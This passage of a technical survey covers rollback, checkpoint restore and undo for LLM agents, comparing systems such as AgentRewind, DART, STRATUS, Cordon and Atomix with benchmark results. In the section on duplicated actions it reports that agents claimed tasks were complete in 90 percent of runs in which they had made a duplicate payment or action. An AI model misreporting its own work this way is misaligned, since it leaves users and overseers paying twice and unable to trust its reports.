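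With DeepSeek-V3, lessons alone scored 70.5 percent, rollback alone 69.4 percent, and the two together 76.8 percent. For Qwen3-14B, the weakest model, the details mattered little. Choosing the checkpoint in one pass lowered the score by only half a point, or about one task out of 271, and a fixed review schedule did very slightly better than RIR's adaptive one.

### A rollback that kept the wrong lesson

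One failed run shows how a wrong diagnosis can spoil the choice of checkpoint and the memory. The agent had to put a clean cloth on a countertop, but it began by picking up a hand towel. It could hold only one object, so every later attempt to pick something up failed with "Nothing happens." The reviewer blamed the sink and the other objects instead of the towel the agent was already holding.

The first two rollbacks returned to a point where the agent was already holding the towel, and on the second, the model's output listed the towel as progress worth keeping. The fourth rollback went back to the start, when the agent's hand was empty. By then the memory contained the false claim that the agent could not pick up the cloth. The agent took the towel again and got stuck in the same place. Six of the nine rollbacks in this run restored the same checkpoint, and the agent ran out of steps.

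A deeper rollback would not have removed the false claim, because RIR keeps its memory outside the checkpoints. The system would have needed to record a confidence level for each lesson, or retest the lesson after rolling back. RIR instructs the model to state the conditions under which an action failed, but here the model got the condition wrong.

### AgentRewind: the agent picks the checkpoint

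*AgentRewind*, from August 2026, lets the agent choose how far back to go. The agent can ask for a list of up to 80 checkpoints, choose one, and write a note to carry back. The software then restores the files and the context together. It reads the model outputs and tool results from before that checkpoint from a log instead of running those steps again, so it doesn't resend any requests the agent made in them.

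The researchers built a benchmark called MettleBench from 82 software engineering tasks. Each task has between 5 and 12 hidden requirements. After every submission, the agent learns only the first requirement it has failed, and the run ends if it fails the same one five times in a row. The table gives success rates in percent, with results from the existing Terminal-Bench 2.0 for comparison.

| What the agent does after a failed submission | MettleBench, GPT-5.4 | MettleBench, GPT-5.4 mini | Terminal-Bench 2.0, GPT-5.4 |
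|---|---|---|---|
| Continues from the current state | 62.2 | 33.7 | 78.7 |
| Restarts with a record of past failures | 78.0 | 43.1 | 70.8 |
| Can rewind to any checkpoint | 87.8 | 51.2 | 83.1 |

Rewinding's lead over restarting on MettleBench was statistically significant with GPT-5.4 but not with GPT-5.4 mini. The researchers also resumed each of 50 stuck runs twice from the same point. Agents finished 30 percent of the runs when they could rewind and 8 percent when they could only continue.

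One task shows why it matters how far back an agent goes. The agent had to repair a library for reading astronomical image files, then catalogue a set of files while leaving six deliberately broken ones untouched. The agent that could only continue used a wrong setting while cataloguing and overwrote the six files. It made new broken files, but they didn't match the originals. The agent that restarted got the originals back each time but lost its repairs to the library, and it failed in all 26 attempts. The agent with AgentRewind made the same mistake, went back to just before the catalogue step, and finished the task with the repairs and the six files intact.

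The researchers then switched off one part of AgentRewind at a time, using GPT-5.4 on MettleBench:

| What the rewind does | Success, percent |
|---|---|
| Restores files and context, carries a note | 87.8 |
| Restores files, keeps the later context, carries a note | 65.9 |
| Restores files and context, carries no note | 51.2 |
| Restores context, leaves the files alone, carries a note | 43.9 |
| No rewinding at all | 62.2 |

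Restoring the context but not the files left the two inconsistent and worked worse than never rewinding. Rewinding without a note also did badly, probably because the agent repeated its failed approach and used up its five attempts.

These results depend on an outside signal that the agent is stuck, which MettleBench provides after each submission. An agent that books travel may get no such signal until the traveller reaches the airport.

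### When the user changes the request

In April 2026, Zhai and colleagues considered a case where the agent has made no mistake but the user changes the request mid-task. Their *earliest-conflict rule* finds the first compensable or irreversible action that conflicts with the new request. It returns to the state just before that action, reversing or compensating for everything from that point on where possible, and has the agent replan the rest.

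Their argument that this is the best restore point counts two costs: compensation and discarded work. It rests on three assumptions:

1. The steps that the agent keeps fit the new request exactly when all the compensable and irreversible actions among them do.
2. Keeping fewer steps never makes compensation cheaper.
3. Keeping fewer steps never reduces the amount of discarded work.

Suppose step i is the first conflict. By the first assumption, the agent can keep at most the first i − 1 steps. By the other two, keeping fewer never saves anything, so the agent should keep exactly the first i − 1 steps.

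The second and third assumptions are usually reasonable, since cancelling two bookings seldom costs less than cancelling one. The first is more doubtful. A draft on disk is reversible, so the rule does not cover it, but the draft can still contradict the new request. Zhai and colleagues answer that the model can rebuild its plans from the context it has kept, which is plausible for a capable model and a short draft.

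The proof also compares only different points to return to, which leaves out the option of correcting one action and keeping the later ones. If the agent sends an unsuitable invitation and then books a good hotel, following the rule means cancelling the hotel too, even though correcting the invitation alone might take less work.

Zhai and colleagues tested the rule on StreamBench, a set of simulated jobs of 12 to 15 steps: planning an event, arranging a trip, and publishing a report. DeepSeek-V3 acted as the agent, and a second copy graded the results from 1 to 5.

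| Response to the changed request | Quality | Earlier steps discarded |
|---|---|---|
| Agent knew of the change from the start | 3.79 | 0 |
| Undo everything and restart | 3.17 | 11.4 |
| Earliest-conflict rule | 3.07 | 0.8 |
| Add the change to the request and carry on | 2.78 | 0 |
| Ignore the change | 1.99 | 0 |

The difference in quality between the rule and a full restart could be due to chance, and the rule discarded far less work. When the user only added something, such as another group of guests, carrying on worked as well as the rule (3.63 against 3.60). When the user imposed a new limit, such as a lower budget, the rule did much better than carrying on (2.72 against 1.92). With a weaker model, Claude Haiku 4.5, the rule scored 2.07, no better than ignoring the change (2.08), while a full restart scored 2.48.

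StreamBench is a weak test of how far back to go. Each change arrived just after the agent's first compensable or irreversible action and contradicted that action, so the right restore point was always one step back. The researchers varied the timing in separate runs, but these used a script in place of the language model. When the change came very late, the rule discarded about 2 steps on average, while a full restart discarded almost 8.

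### One lunch order, two restore points

RIR's rule and the earliest-conflict rule are both meant to keep as much work as possible, but they can give different restore points. Suppose a user asks an agent to order lunch for 20 people and, after step 4, says the food must be vegetarian.

| Step | Action | Class |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Reads the guest list | Read-only |
| 2 | Saves a menu with beef to a file | Reversible |
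| 3 | Looks up the caterer's prices | Read-only |
| 4 | Orders the beef, with a 15-euro fee to cancel | Compensable |

The earliest-conflict rule skips step 2, because saving a file is reversible, and stops at step 4. The agent cancels the order for 15 euros and returns to the state after step 3. The beef menu is still in the file and in the agent's context, so the agent has to notice that the menu is out of date.

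Under RIR's rule, the agent checks whether the cause of the problem is still present in the state it would return to. If the diagnosis is that the menu contains beef, the cause is still present after step 3, so the agent goes back to the state after step 1. It can keep the caterer's prices in memory as a fact. But RIR has no step for compensation, so the caterer would still be preparing beef for 20.

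(RIR treats the goal as fixed, so it isn't designed for a change of mind. The comparison works equally well if the user had asked for vegetarian food at the start and the agent overlooked it.)

If the file had contained only the number of guests, both rules would have selected the state after step 3. They differ here because the earliest-conflict rule counts only actions that are hard or impossible to reverse, while RIR counts anything in the state that would cause the same failure again. Similarly, the agent could have put down the hand towel at any time, so the earliest-conflict rule would not have counted the action that blocked all the others.

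The best recovery for the lunch is to return the files and context to their state after step 1 and cancel the order, which uses part of each rule.

### Paying twice after a restore

If the agent returns to the state after step 1 and nobody cancels the lunch order, it may order lunch again. In the same way, the conference organiser's agent might book a second hall, and a restored agent can pay the same bill twice.

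*ACRFence* (Zheng, Yang and colleagues, 2026) found that an agent repeated a bank transfer under a new reference number in all 10 trials when it was restored to a point before the transfer, and in none of 10 trials without a restore.

Whether an action repeats also depends on the software that saves and resumes the agent's work. *Resume Means Resume* (2026) reports tests with live models. In one, an agent charged a customer once and did not charge again when a new run resumed its saved session. In another, a tool waited for a person's approval and ran once when it came. When the person resumed the same run with an edited decision, the tool ran again, using the value from the original decision.

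Even without a restore, an agent can repeat an action if a reply gets lost, as in the car-hire example. The safeguard there was to check whether the booking had gone through before retrying.

Li (2026), in *Where Does Exactly-Once Live?*, tested how well this works in 25,930 runs with simulated services such as billing, email and ticketing. When the service had acted and only the reply was lost, the strongest models duplicated the action in 0.5 percent of runs if their instructions told them to act exactly once. When the first request was still being processed, they checked, found nothing, tried again, and produced a duplicate in 56 percent of runs.

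Li also proves that more checking can't solve this. Suppose the service never received the request. To finish the task, the agent must eventually send it again, say after an hour. Suppose instead that the service did receive it but takes more than an hour to act. The agent sees the same thing during that hour, so it sends the request again, and the service carries out both. Waiting helps only if the agent knows the longest possible delay.

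### Idempotency keys

The usual remedy is an *idempotency key*, a label that the sender attaches to a request. The service carries out a request with a given key at most once and returns the original result if the key arrives again, so the sender can repeat the request as often as necessary with the same key. When Li made every simulated service accept keys, the share of runs with duplicates fell from 28 to 4 percent. In all the remaining cases, the agent had either sent its first attempt without a key or changed the key when it retried.

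A restore makes a changed key much more likely. Li's agents still had the first request in their context and could copy its key. An agent restored to an earlier point no longer has the request or its key, so the model writes the request again and may invent a new key. If it does, the service treats the request as a new payment. For the same reason, the cloud provider AWS warns developers against using non-deterministic identifiers as keys.

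Software can calculate the key instead of leaving it to the model. *Verified Tool Calls Improve LLM Agent Reliability Under Non-Atomic Failures* (2026) derives it from the agent's identity, the type of action, the content of the request and the time period. This works if the restored agent sends exactly the same content in the same period. If the model writes "Invoice 52, lunch" the first time and "Lunch, invoice 52" the second, the key changes and the customer may pay twice. But if the user wants two identical payments in the same period, both get the same key and the service drops the second.

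A key based on something that doesn't vary with the model's wording would be safer. For a payment, it could be the invoice number, and for a booking, the number of a step in a plan the user has approved. The software has to store that number somewhere the restore doesn't affect. If the restored agent asks to pay a different amount under the same key, a billing service like the one in Li's tests rejects the request, so the customer doesn't pay twice and the agent gets an error it can investigate.

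An idempotency key can't determine whether the first action should stand. If the agent went back to choose another caterer, the new order is a different action and needs its own key, and somebody still has to cancel the old order. The restored agent therefore needs a list of every external effect since the checkpoint. AgentRewind's note could include this list, but only if the model writes it. A log that the software keeps automatically, like the one in RAC, is more reliable.

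The user also cannot rely on the agent to report a duplicate. Li's agents reported that the task was complete in 90 percent of the runs in which they had duplicated an action. Automatic tests of the final result can miss duplicates too. In the study by Dokme and colleagues, 84 runs passed the tests for personal-app tasks, but 40 of them had left the original error in place, and in some of those the error was a duplicate payment.

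## Undoing one subtask after later work has used its result

RIR and AgentRewind return to a checkpoint and undo all later changes to the state they cover. Some agent software can instead undo a single *subtask*, a part of a task with its own result, and keep the subtasks that followed. This avoids redoing the later subtasks, but they may depend on the result that was removed.

*DART* (Yang, Li and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a scheduling assistant with two subtasks. The first reads three people's calendars and proposes meeting times, and the second picks a time and sends the invitations. The calendar data then turn out to have been out of date. The software can restore the first subtask to its starting point and run it again, but the invitations have already gone out.

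### A history that could never have happened

Suppose the stale data gave two possible times, Tuesday at 10 and Wednesday at 2, and the assistant invited everyone for Tuesday. Rerunning the first subtask with fresh data gives Wednesday at 2 and Thursday at 9. The assistant's record now shows a choice between Wednesday and Thursday, followed by invitations for Tuesday. No single run could have produced that record, because in the second subtask the assistant can only pick from the list it receives.

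The software permits the restore because it has a saved state and an allowed way to continue from it. Yang and colleagues call this controller legality. A permitted restore can still lack what they call semantic validity, which requires the restored subtask and the later work to fit together as parts of one possible run.

Restoring a checkpoint in LangGraph reruns only the steps after it, according to *Use time travel* in LangChain's LangGraph documentation. Those steps can include model calls and requests to outside services, which may return different results. If they do, and another subtask has already acted on the old results, that subtask's work will no longer match the new ones.

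*Undo differences between Z2 and Z3* (Fulton, 2006) gives a small example from the ZODB database. Transactions T1 and T2 run the same code, which adds an item x to a folder unless x is already there. T1 adds x, so T2 finds it and adds nothing. Undoing T2 is harmless, but undoing T1 alone removes x, which T2 relied on being in the folder. A check for conflicting writes would miss this problem because T2 wrote nothing to the folder and depends on T1 only through what it read.

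If T2 had not yet committed, a database could have dealt with this by a cascading abort. The assistant's invitations are past that stage.

### How DART picks a restore point

DART is a recovery system for agents that follow a *finite-state machine*, a fixed list of states and the allowed moves between them. For each kind of subtask, people specify in advance where it starts, when it counts as committed or finished, what information it takes in and passes on, and which of its effects rule out a rollback. DART saves checkpoints at the start of each subtask and when it meets those conditions.

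When an action fails, DART first works out which occurrence of which subtask it belonged to. It then checks which of that subtask's boundaries are recoverable, looks up the checkpoints saved there, and picks one to restore. A boundary has to pass four tests:

- It is *decidable* if it belongs to exactly one occurrence of the subtask. In one test, a scheduling agent filled a slot, reopened it and changed it to a Friday. Without a number for each occurrence, two of them matched, and restoring the older one would have erased the Friday.
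- It is *closed* if the subtask has a complete result to hand on. A navigation agent may be allowed to mark a stop as ready while the user is still choosing the place, but that stop is not complete.
- It is *separable* if restarting there repeats only the failed subtask's own steps.
- It is *controllable* if the policy on external effects allows the agent to go back past that point.

DART then checks the remaining checkpoints for conflicts with committed work and with the effect policy. If A(f) is the set of checkpoints that pass everything after failure f, DART restores

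c\*(f) = max A(f),

which is the most recent one. If the set is empty, or if DART cannot tell which subtask failed, it blocks the partial rollback and reruns the whole task.

This rule resembles RIR's, but RIR selects the latest checkpoint that removes the cause of the failure, while DART's choice does not depend on the cause. A list of times from a stale calendar can be complete and well formed but wrong, so it could pass DART's test for a closed boundary.

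Zhang and Liu (2026), in *Recoverability as a System Primitive for Long-Horizon AI Agents*, describe the same weakness in systems that restore the newest checkpoint. In their example, an agent saves an approved document at checkpoint A and a later edit at checkpoint B, but the edit fails a required check. They want the system to select A if the approval still applies. DART would select A only if the people who wrote its commit conditions had included that check.

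### Detecting that committed work has used the result

To find conflicts with later work, DART keeps two sets for each occurrence of a subtask. The read set R contains the information its steps read, and the write set W contains what they produced. Subtask q depends on an earlier subtask p if

W(p) ∩ R(q) ≠ ∅,

meaning that q read at least one thing that p wrote. If q has committed, DART will not roll back p alone. The calendar example, with a third subtask added, looks like this:

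| Subtask | Reads | Writes |
|---|---|---|
| Propose times | Three calendars | Candidate times |
| Send invitations | Candidate times, email addresses | Meeting time, invitations |
| Draft the agenda | Minutes of the last meeting | Agenda |

The candidate times are in the first subtask's write set and the second's read set, so DART blocks the rollback once the invitations are out. The agenda has no such link to the candidate times, so it would not prevent a rollback.

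One committed subtask that read the result is enough to block the undo, so DART can stop looking as soon as it finds one. Undoing the error along with all the work that depends on it would require finding the whole chain of dependent subtasks.

DART fills in the sets from human-reviewed descriptions that deliberately include anything a subtask might read or write, so it will block some harmless rollbacks. It also compares the kinds of information a subtask used without checking whether that information would change. If the fresh calendars gave the same list, the invitations would still be correct, but DART would block the rollback anyway.

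*Tracking State Footprints* (Mraz, Şerban and colleagues, 2026) proposes a finer test, under which a result stays valid as long as nothing in its read set has changed since. The assistant could apply it by making the new list separately before deciding what to do about the invitations. A person would probably go further and keep the invitations if Tuesday at 10 was anywhere on the new list.

Leaving an item out of the read set is more dangerous than including an unnecessary one. In a programming task that Mraz and colleagues studied, one agent removed a feature from a shared component that another agent's code still used. The plan didn't list this dependency, so the problem surfaced only when the final tests failed. Running the subtasks in parallel according to the plan took about 40 percent less time than running them in sequence, but the code had errors. After a model added the missing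 dependencies to the plan, the code was correct and the work still finished 1.23 times as fast as in sequence. Mraz and colleagues propose that the software record everything an agent sees through its tools and inputs, which would catch reads that nobody had planned.

### The argument for blocking

Yang and colleagues argue that software restoring single subtasks has to refuse some of the rollbacks it could carry out. Their proof has four steps:

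1. Subtask q read something that subtask p wrote, and q has committed.
2. By assumption, q's committed state depends on what it read.
3. The software rolls back p, leaves q committed, and does nothing else about q.
4. Part of q's state now has no support in the history, so the software cannot guarantee an outcome equivalent to a correct run.

The argument depends mostly on its second step. The sets show that q read the result, but not that the result made a difference. The proof therefore establishes only that inconsistency is possible, so "cannot guarantee" is the right wording. Yang and colleagues also write in their introduction that software which allows every permitted rollback will produce invalid runs. The proof does not establish this, because the retry might return the same answer.

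The third step also limits the proof, which does not apply if the software compensates for q, marks it as invalid, or rolls it back together with p. Blocking is necessary only if the software can do none of these. Mraz and colleagues prefer to undo the failed task's changes together with the tasks that read them, while unrelated tasks continue. For the meeting, that would mean cancelling the invitations and running both subtasks again.

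DART's opposite guarantee is that any rollback it allows leaves no committed work unsupported. This depends on the sets being complete, so an unplanned read like the one in the programming task would break the guarantee.

### Restoring to the start of a subtask

Yang and colleagues tested DART with model-driven agents in three domains: planning a route with several stops, filling in a schedule, and diagnosing and repairing a fault. They caused failures at chosen actions and ran each case five times. In 21 cases, which they call commitment-sensitive, recovery had to preserve work already committed. The table gives the median number of steps each method repeated in those cases.

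| Domain | Rerun of the whole task | Restore to an earlier fixed point | Restore to the subtask's start | DART |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Navigation | 18 | 4 | Failed | 1 |
| Scheduling | 29 | Not tested | Failed | 1 |
| Diagnosis | 16.5 | 5 | Failed | 2 |

Restoring to the subtask's start failed in all of these cases, while the other methods succeeded wherever the researchers tried them. DART was also much faster than a rerun. In scheduling, DART took a median of 1.1 seconds to get from the failure to the next milestone, compared with 34.7 seconds for a rerun.

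The failures at the subtask's start are weaker evidence than they look. In navigation, the restore happened, but the finished task did not meet its requirements. In scheduling and diagnosis, Yang and colleagues observed no local recovery, so those runs do not show a restore producing an invalid history. The earlier fixed point also worked without DART's checks in both domains where they tested it, though it took a few more steps.

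In 12 ordinary cases with no committed work at risk, restoring to the subtask's start always succeeded and repeated the same number of steps as DART did.

The case that Yang and colleagues call decisive also differs from the calendar example. A scheduling agent had submitted its form and then failed while producing the final output. DART repeated one step, while a rerun repeated 26, and this held for all five model families they tried. (In a navigation case, DART succeeded in only 80 percent of runs with a GPT model and in all runs with the other four.) But the scheduling agent could keep the submission and redo what came after it. In the calendar example, the committed work used the faulty result, so DART would block the rollback and rerun everything.

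### The comparison with LangGraph

Yang and colleagues then built a recovery method from LangGraph's checkpoints and compared it with DART in navigation and scheduling. Both methods succeeded in all ordinary cases and in all commitment-sensitive navigation cases. In commitment-sensitive scheduling cases, DART always succeeded and the LangGraph method never did. DART repeated one step in those cases, compared with 25.5 for a rerun.

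Other results in the paper are hard to reconcile with that zero. The same LangGraph method succeeded in all its scheduling runs on a set balanced between ordinary and commitment-sensitive cases. It also succeeded every time on a scheduling case tested with five model families, where it repeated one step.

A separate test gives clearer support for blocking. The researchers requested a rollback of one time-slot choice after two later subtasks had used it and committed, and DART blocked it. When they switched off the check for committed work, DART allowed the rollback and lost both later results. A LangGraph-style restore invalidated the same two. Switching off the check also lost one committed result in navigation and one in diagnosis.

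They also removed other parts of DART. When forced to accept a permitted but incomplete boundary, DART recorded an unresolved stop or time slot as finished. When they dropped the number that distinguishes repeated occurrences of a subtask, 20 of 291 candidates became ambiguous.

Even a valid restore point is of limited use if the underlying software repeats finished work. *Resume Means Resume* found that LangGraph reran recorded work after the process was killed, but not after an ordinary pause. DART assumes that the restore itself is reliable.

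### Thirty-five recoveries admitted, twelve blocked

Across five domains, 47 recoveries reached DART's final check. It admitted 35 and blocked 12, seven because of the policy on external effects and five because committed work had used the result. None of the 35 admitted recoveries broke the researchers' requirements, but all 12 blocked rollbacks did when the researchers forced them through.

These are good results from a small test. Of the 47 recoveries, 28 came from the two additional domains, data processing and travel planning, which used scripted agents without a live model. The check for committed work blocked only one recovery in each domain. Even if the 35 admitted recoveries were a random sample, a system that got 8 percent of such decisions wrong would still get all 35 right about one time in 20.

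The researchers took the requirements from specifications they had fixed beforehand, and they did not have several independent reviewers check the results. For navigation and scheduling, the specifications covered the final result and the earlier committed work but included no separate check for lasting external effects, so a run that sent a second set of invitations might have passed.

### Handwritten boundaries and visible failures

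In each of the three model-driven domains, people had to review three kinds of subtask, with ten commit and exit conditions in total. That is manageable for an agent with 12 to 14 states, but an agent that can run any command or visit any website has no short list of states to review. In the one timed session, one of the paper's authors, who had not built the original system, took 27 minutes to reproduce the final scheduling configuration exactly. Someone new to the system might need longer.

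DART also responds only to visible failures, such as a timeout, a missing input, a tool error or a broken rule about what a step must return. The stale calendar caused none of these, since the first subtask received data, produced a list and finished normally. Somebody would have to notice the clash and report which subtask was at fault before DART could decide anything.

By the time someone finds an error, more work may have used the subtask's result. The errors that DART leaves to others to find are therefore likely to have the most committed dependent work.

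### Is it safe to rerun the whole task?

Yang and colleagues describe rerunning the whole task as always safe but wasteful, and DART falls back on it whenever it blocks a partial rollback. This is reasonable for work that stays inside the agent's own files and memory, because all of it restarts from the same point and no old result remains to contradict a new one.

In the calendar example, rerunning the work leaves three people with two meetings each. The assistant reads the calendars again, picks Wednesday at 2 and sends three new invitations. The rerun replaces the assistant's record of the Tuesday at 10 invitations but doesn't cancel them, so they are still in the participants' inboxes.

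The fallback also conflicts with DART's reason for blocking. Seven of the 12 blocked recoveries would have gone back past an effect the policy did not allow the agent to go back past. A rerun goes back past that effect and every earlier one. In the scheduling case where the agent had already submitted the form, a rerun would presumably submit it again, yet the benchmark recorded the rerun as a success.

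Mraz and colleagues point out that rerunning failed work is safe if the work is deterministic and idempotent, but that an agent's work is usually neither. The model may produce a different output when rerun, and its tool calls may repeat external effects. LangChain advises developers to design their workflows to have both properties. AWS tells developers to limit a step to one attempt if it charges a card or sends a single text message.

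An invitation for a different time is a new action, like the order with another caterer, so an idempotency key would not help here. Somebody still has to cancel the old invitation.

One remedy is to compensate before rerunning anything. *Planarian* does this for remote services it can reverse, applying the compensating actions in reverse order and then restoring the local files. Brown and Patterson did something similar in an older system for email. Their email store, described in *Undo for Operators*, replays users' logged actions after a repair and compensates for any inconsistencies that outsiders could see.

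If no suitable compensation exists, the software may have to stop. Zhang and Liu argue that a system must be able to refuse to continue automatically, even when it has a good checkpoint. *When Can Agents Safely Checkpoint, Fork, Restore, and Merge?* (Zheng, Song and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of an agent buying one laptop for a school. The agent saves a checkpoint, gets approval for one purchase and authorises payment to one supplier. If it then restores the checkpoint to consider another supplier, it may ask for approval again or pay twice.

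Their checker uses a record that the agent cannot alter. It works out which ways of finishing the task would still obey the school's rules, and rejects the restore if there are none. The researchers proved the central properties in Lean, a program that checks mathematical proofs. But the checker needs a full description of the task and its rules, which few assistants that book meetings will have.

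For the meeting, there are at least four possible responses:

| Response | What the participants have afterwards |
|---|---|
| Restore the first subtask only | An invitation for Tuesday, which no longer matches the assistant's list |
| Rerun the whole task | Invitations for both Tuesday and Wednesday |
| Cancel the invitations, then rerun | A cancellation for Tuesday and an invitation for Wednesday |
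| Make a new list first, then move the meeting if necessary | One invitation, changed to Wednesday |

The last option usually disturbs people least. If everyone is still free on Tuesday, the assistant sends nothing, whereas cancelling first would send each participant two unnecessary messages. The assistant does need to keep the original invitation's identifier so that it can change that meeting instead of creating another.

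## Treating a whole task as one transaction

The scheduling assistant had to correct its invitations because it sent them before anyone had checked its work. If it had held them until the end of the task, somebody might have found the stale calendar data before the participants received the wrong invitations. Several systems work roughly this way, treating a whole task or a large part of one as the unit of undo. The agent does the work, software checks it, and the changes become permanent only if they pass.

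### STRATUS: reversing repairs that make things worse

An agent that repairs a cloud service has to try its repairs on a system that customers are using, and a bad repair can turn a small fault into an outage. *STRATUS* (Chen, Pan and colleagues, 2025) divides the job among four agents. One detects the failure and another diagnoses it, and neither may change anything. A third plans a repair and carries it out as a transaction of at most 20 commands. The fourth reverses the transaction if it fails.

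To decide whether a repair has failed, STRATUS calculates the severity μ of the system's state s:

μ(s) = w₁|A| + w₂|V| + w₃|L|

A is the set of active alerts, V the set of broken service agreements and L the set of unhealthy machines. Each w is a positive weight, and a complete crash has infinite severity. STRATUS commits the transaction if severity is no higher after the last command than it was before the first.

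Severity may rise during the transaction, because many repairs begin by shutting something down. In one of the paper's examples, the agent moves work off a faulty machine. Severity rises from 12 to 18, then falls to 9, and the transaction commits. In another, the agent installs a bad software version. Severity rises from 15 to 24 to 30, and the undo agent brings it back to 15.

Chen and colleagues call this property *transactional no-regression*, which means that between transactions, severity is never higher than it was when STRATUS first detected the failure. The proof is by induction. Reading changes nothing, a committed transaction leaves severity no higher than before, and an aborted one returns it to its starting level. But the rule doesn't require improvement, so a repair that clears one alert and sets off another would still commit.

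### One writer and a faithful undo

The proof assumes that only one agent at a time can change the system. A lock enforces this among STRATUS's own agents, but it doesn't stop anyone else from making changes. If an engineer edits a setting while a transaction is open, undoing the transaction could overwrite the edit. An unrelated fault could also raise the severity and make STRATUS reverse a good repair. The lock hides a transaction's intermediate states only from the other agents, so customers in the second example would have experienced the states at 24 and 30.

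The proof also assumes that undoing a transaction restores the earlier state exactly. STRATUS keeps an *undo stack*, a list that records each change and the state of the affected resource. The undo agent works through the list from newest to oldest, the same order in which a saga compensates.

This works fairly well on Kubernetes, the platform used in the tests, because Kubernetes keeps a description of how the system should look and continually adjusts the system to match. Restoring the old description is usually enough. STRATUS also blocks some commands it could not reverse, and it moves files to a backup volume instead of deleting them. Chen and colleagues concede that perfect undo remains difficult for an application's own data and for anything outside the cluster. For example, restoring a web shop's settings won't recover the orders it lost while the settings were wrong.

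The limit of 20 commands keeps the lock from being held for too long. To support this limit, Chen and colleagues report that STRATUS solved no problems when allowed 3 steps and about 54 percent when allowed 10, and that results levelled off after 15. But that test limited the total steps per problem, so it provides little evidence about where one transaction should end and the next begin.

### STRATUS with and without undo

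Chen and colleagues tested STRATUS on simulated cloud failures from two benchmarks, AIOpsLab and ITBench. The table shows the percentage of repair problems solved. All results used GPT-4o, a model from 2024.

| Version | AIOpsLab (13 problems) | ITBench (18 problems) |
|---|---|---|
| STRATUS | 69.2 | 50.0 |
| STRATUS, retrying without undo | 23.1 | 50.0 |
| STRATUS, one attempt only | 15.4 | 11.1 |
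| Best other agent | 46.2 | 9.2 |

On AIOpsLab, STRATUS solved nine problems with undo and only three without it, where each new attempt started from whatever state the last one had left. On ITBench, undo made no difference. Chen and colleagues explain that in eight of the 18 problems, restarting the failed programs was enough to clear the fault that the benchmark had inserted. The undo agent therefore had little to do on ITBench, though a restart wouldn't fix a real misconfiguration.

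The AIOpsLab result rests on six problems and comes from the best of five settings for the randomness of the model's output. At the other four settings, STRATUS solved between 33 and 56 percent. Retrying is also slow. STRATUS took about 14 minutes per AIOpsLab problem and cost 88 cents, while the next best agent took less than 4 minutes and cost 21 cents.

The check's protection depends on what it measures. In one problem, every program was running normally, but 115 of 117 test requests failed because a service was using the wrong program file. STRATUS detected the failure because it sends test requests before it declares a repair finished. The check would miss damage that sets off no alert and breaks no test request.

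### Cordon: a shadow copy and an outbox

STRATUS changes the live system and reverses the changes if necessary. Chen, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *Cordon*, keep the changes away from the real files and the outside world until the task is finished. Their system sits between the agent and its tools:

1. When the agent calls a tool, Cordon assigns the call to the transaction for the current task.
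2. Changes to files go into a *shadow copy*. The agent's later reads come from this copy, so it can build on its own edits while everyone else still sees the old files.
3. Outward actions, such as messages, go into an *outbox*. Each entry records the recipient, the content, the results it was based on and an idempotency key.
4. At the end, Cordon checks the file changes and the waiting actions together against the user's request, the agent's permissions and the system's rules.
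5. If the task passes, Cordon moves the changes into the real files and releases the approved actions. If it fails, Cordon discards both.

Checking the task as a whole can reveal problems that aren't visible in any single call. In the paper's main example, an agent investigating an outage reads logs that contain an access key, summarises them and prepares a message to its colleagues. Reading logs and messaging colleagues are both normal, but the message may pass on the key. Cordon records that the message came from the summary and the summary from the logs, so it can stop the message.

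The commit is all-or-nothing only for the files. If the outbox holds 30 emails and the mail service fails after sending 12, then 12 people already have theirs. Cordon writes down every planned action before it starts, so that after a crash it can finish or reverse the file changes. It resends a message that may have gone out only if it has evidence that the first attempt failed.

### What Cordon restores and what it costs

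Chen, Dong and colleagues tested rollback on five scripted failures, with 15 trials in all. In each trial, they ran a bad step, rolled it back and checked whether the task could continue. They compared Cordon with three ways of restoring files with Git, a version-control program. The times are medians in milliseconds.

| Method | Rollback alone | Whole recovery | Differences left in the files | Could continue |
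|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cordon | 4 | 179 | 0 | 15 of 15 |
| Git restore | 11 | 100 | 73 | 0 of 15 |
| Git reset | 12 | 100 | 73 | 0 of 15 |
| Git reset and clean | 22 | 111 | 0 | 12 of 15 |

Git's restore and reset commands left behind new files that Git wasn't tracking. The clean command removed them but did not restore file permissions, which one of the five failures had changed. Cordon's rollback is quick because it only discards the shadow copy. However, its whole recovery took the longest because it does the copying and record-keeping before anything goes wrong. None of these trials required Cordon to take back a message it had already released.

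Across 45 tasks that each contained a risky action, mean time per task rose from 25.6 to 31.4 seconds when Cordon asked for approval and always received it. The increase includes the wait for approval, which could be much longer if the person is away. Excluding that wait, Cordon's own work took up 22 to 23 percent of the running time. Cordon also copies the working folder before it runs a command, so commands start more slowly in large projects.

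On ordinary tasks, Cordon hardly affected success. Agents solved 90 percent of a set of τ-bench tasks with Cordon and 87.5 percent without it. They solved every task in a set from Terminal-Bench both with and without it.

### Atomix: waiting for earlier work to finish

When several agents work at once, an acceptable change can still come too early. For example, if three agents plan the same trip in parallel and only the best itinerary should be kept, whoever chooses it must first know that all three have finished. *Atomix* (Mohammadi, Potamitis and colleagues, 2026) gives a rule for this.

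Atomix gives each tool call an *epoch*, a number that fixes its place in the order of work. For each resource, such as a file or a customer record, it also keeps a *frontier*, which is the epoch up to which all work on that resource has finished. A transaction with epoch e may commit when

frontier(r) ≥ e for every resource r that it touches.

Suppose agent A is working on a guest list at epoch 5 and agent B changes the same list at epoch 6. B finishes first, but the list's frontier is still at 4, so B's change has to wait. Once A finishes, the frontier can move to 6 and both changes can commit in order. An agent at epoch 7 that edits only the menu doesn't have to wait for either.

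Atomix relies on the agents' coordination software to move the frontier. If that software moves it too early, the guarantee fails. If A hangs, the frontier stays at 4 and B waits until someone or something declares A dead.

The rule only works for changes that Atomix can delay. An agent comparing hotel prices has to call the hotels' websites straight away, so Atomix lets such calls through and runs a compensating action if the transaction aborts. It holds irreversible actions, such as sending emails, until the commit.

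Mohammadi and colleagues made 30 percent of tool calls fail and ran 30 tasks from each of three benchmarks, WebArena (websites), OSWorld (desktop programs) and τ-bench (customer service). The table gives success rates in percent.

| Method | WebArena | OSWorld | τ-bench |
|---|---|---|---|
| Atomix | 57.2 | 37.0 | 53.5 |
| Restore a snapshot and retry | 53.2 | 37.1 | 41.0 |
| Compensate, but never retry | 7.8 | 0.5 | 7.7 |
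| No transactions and no retries | 3.3 | 0.0 | 0.0 |

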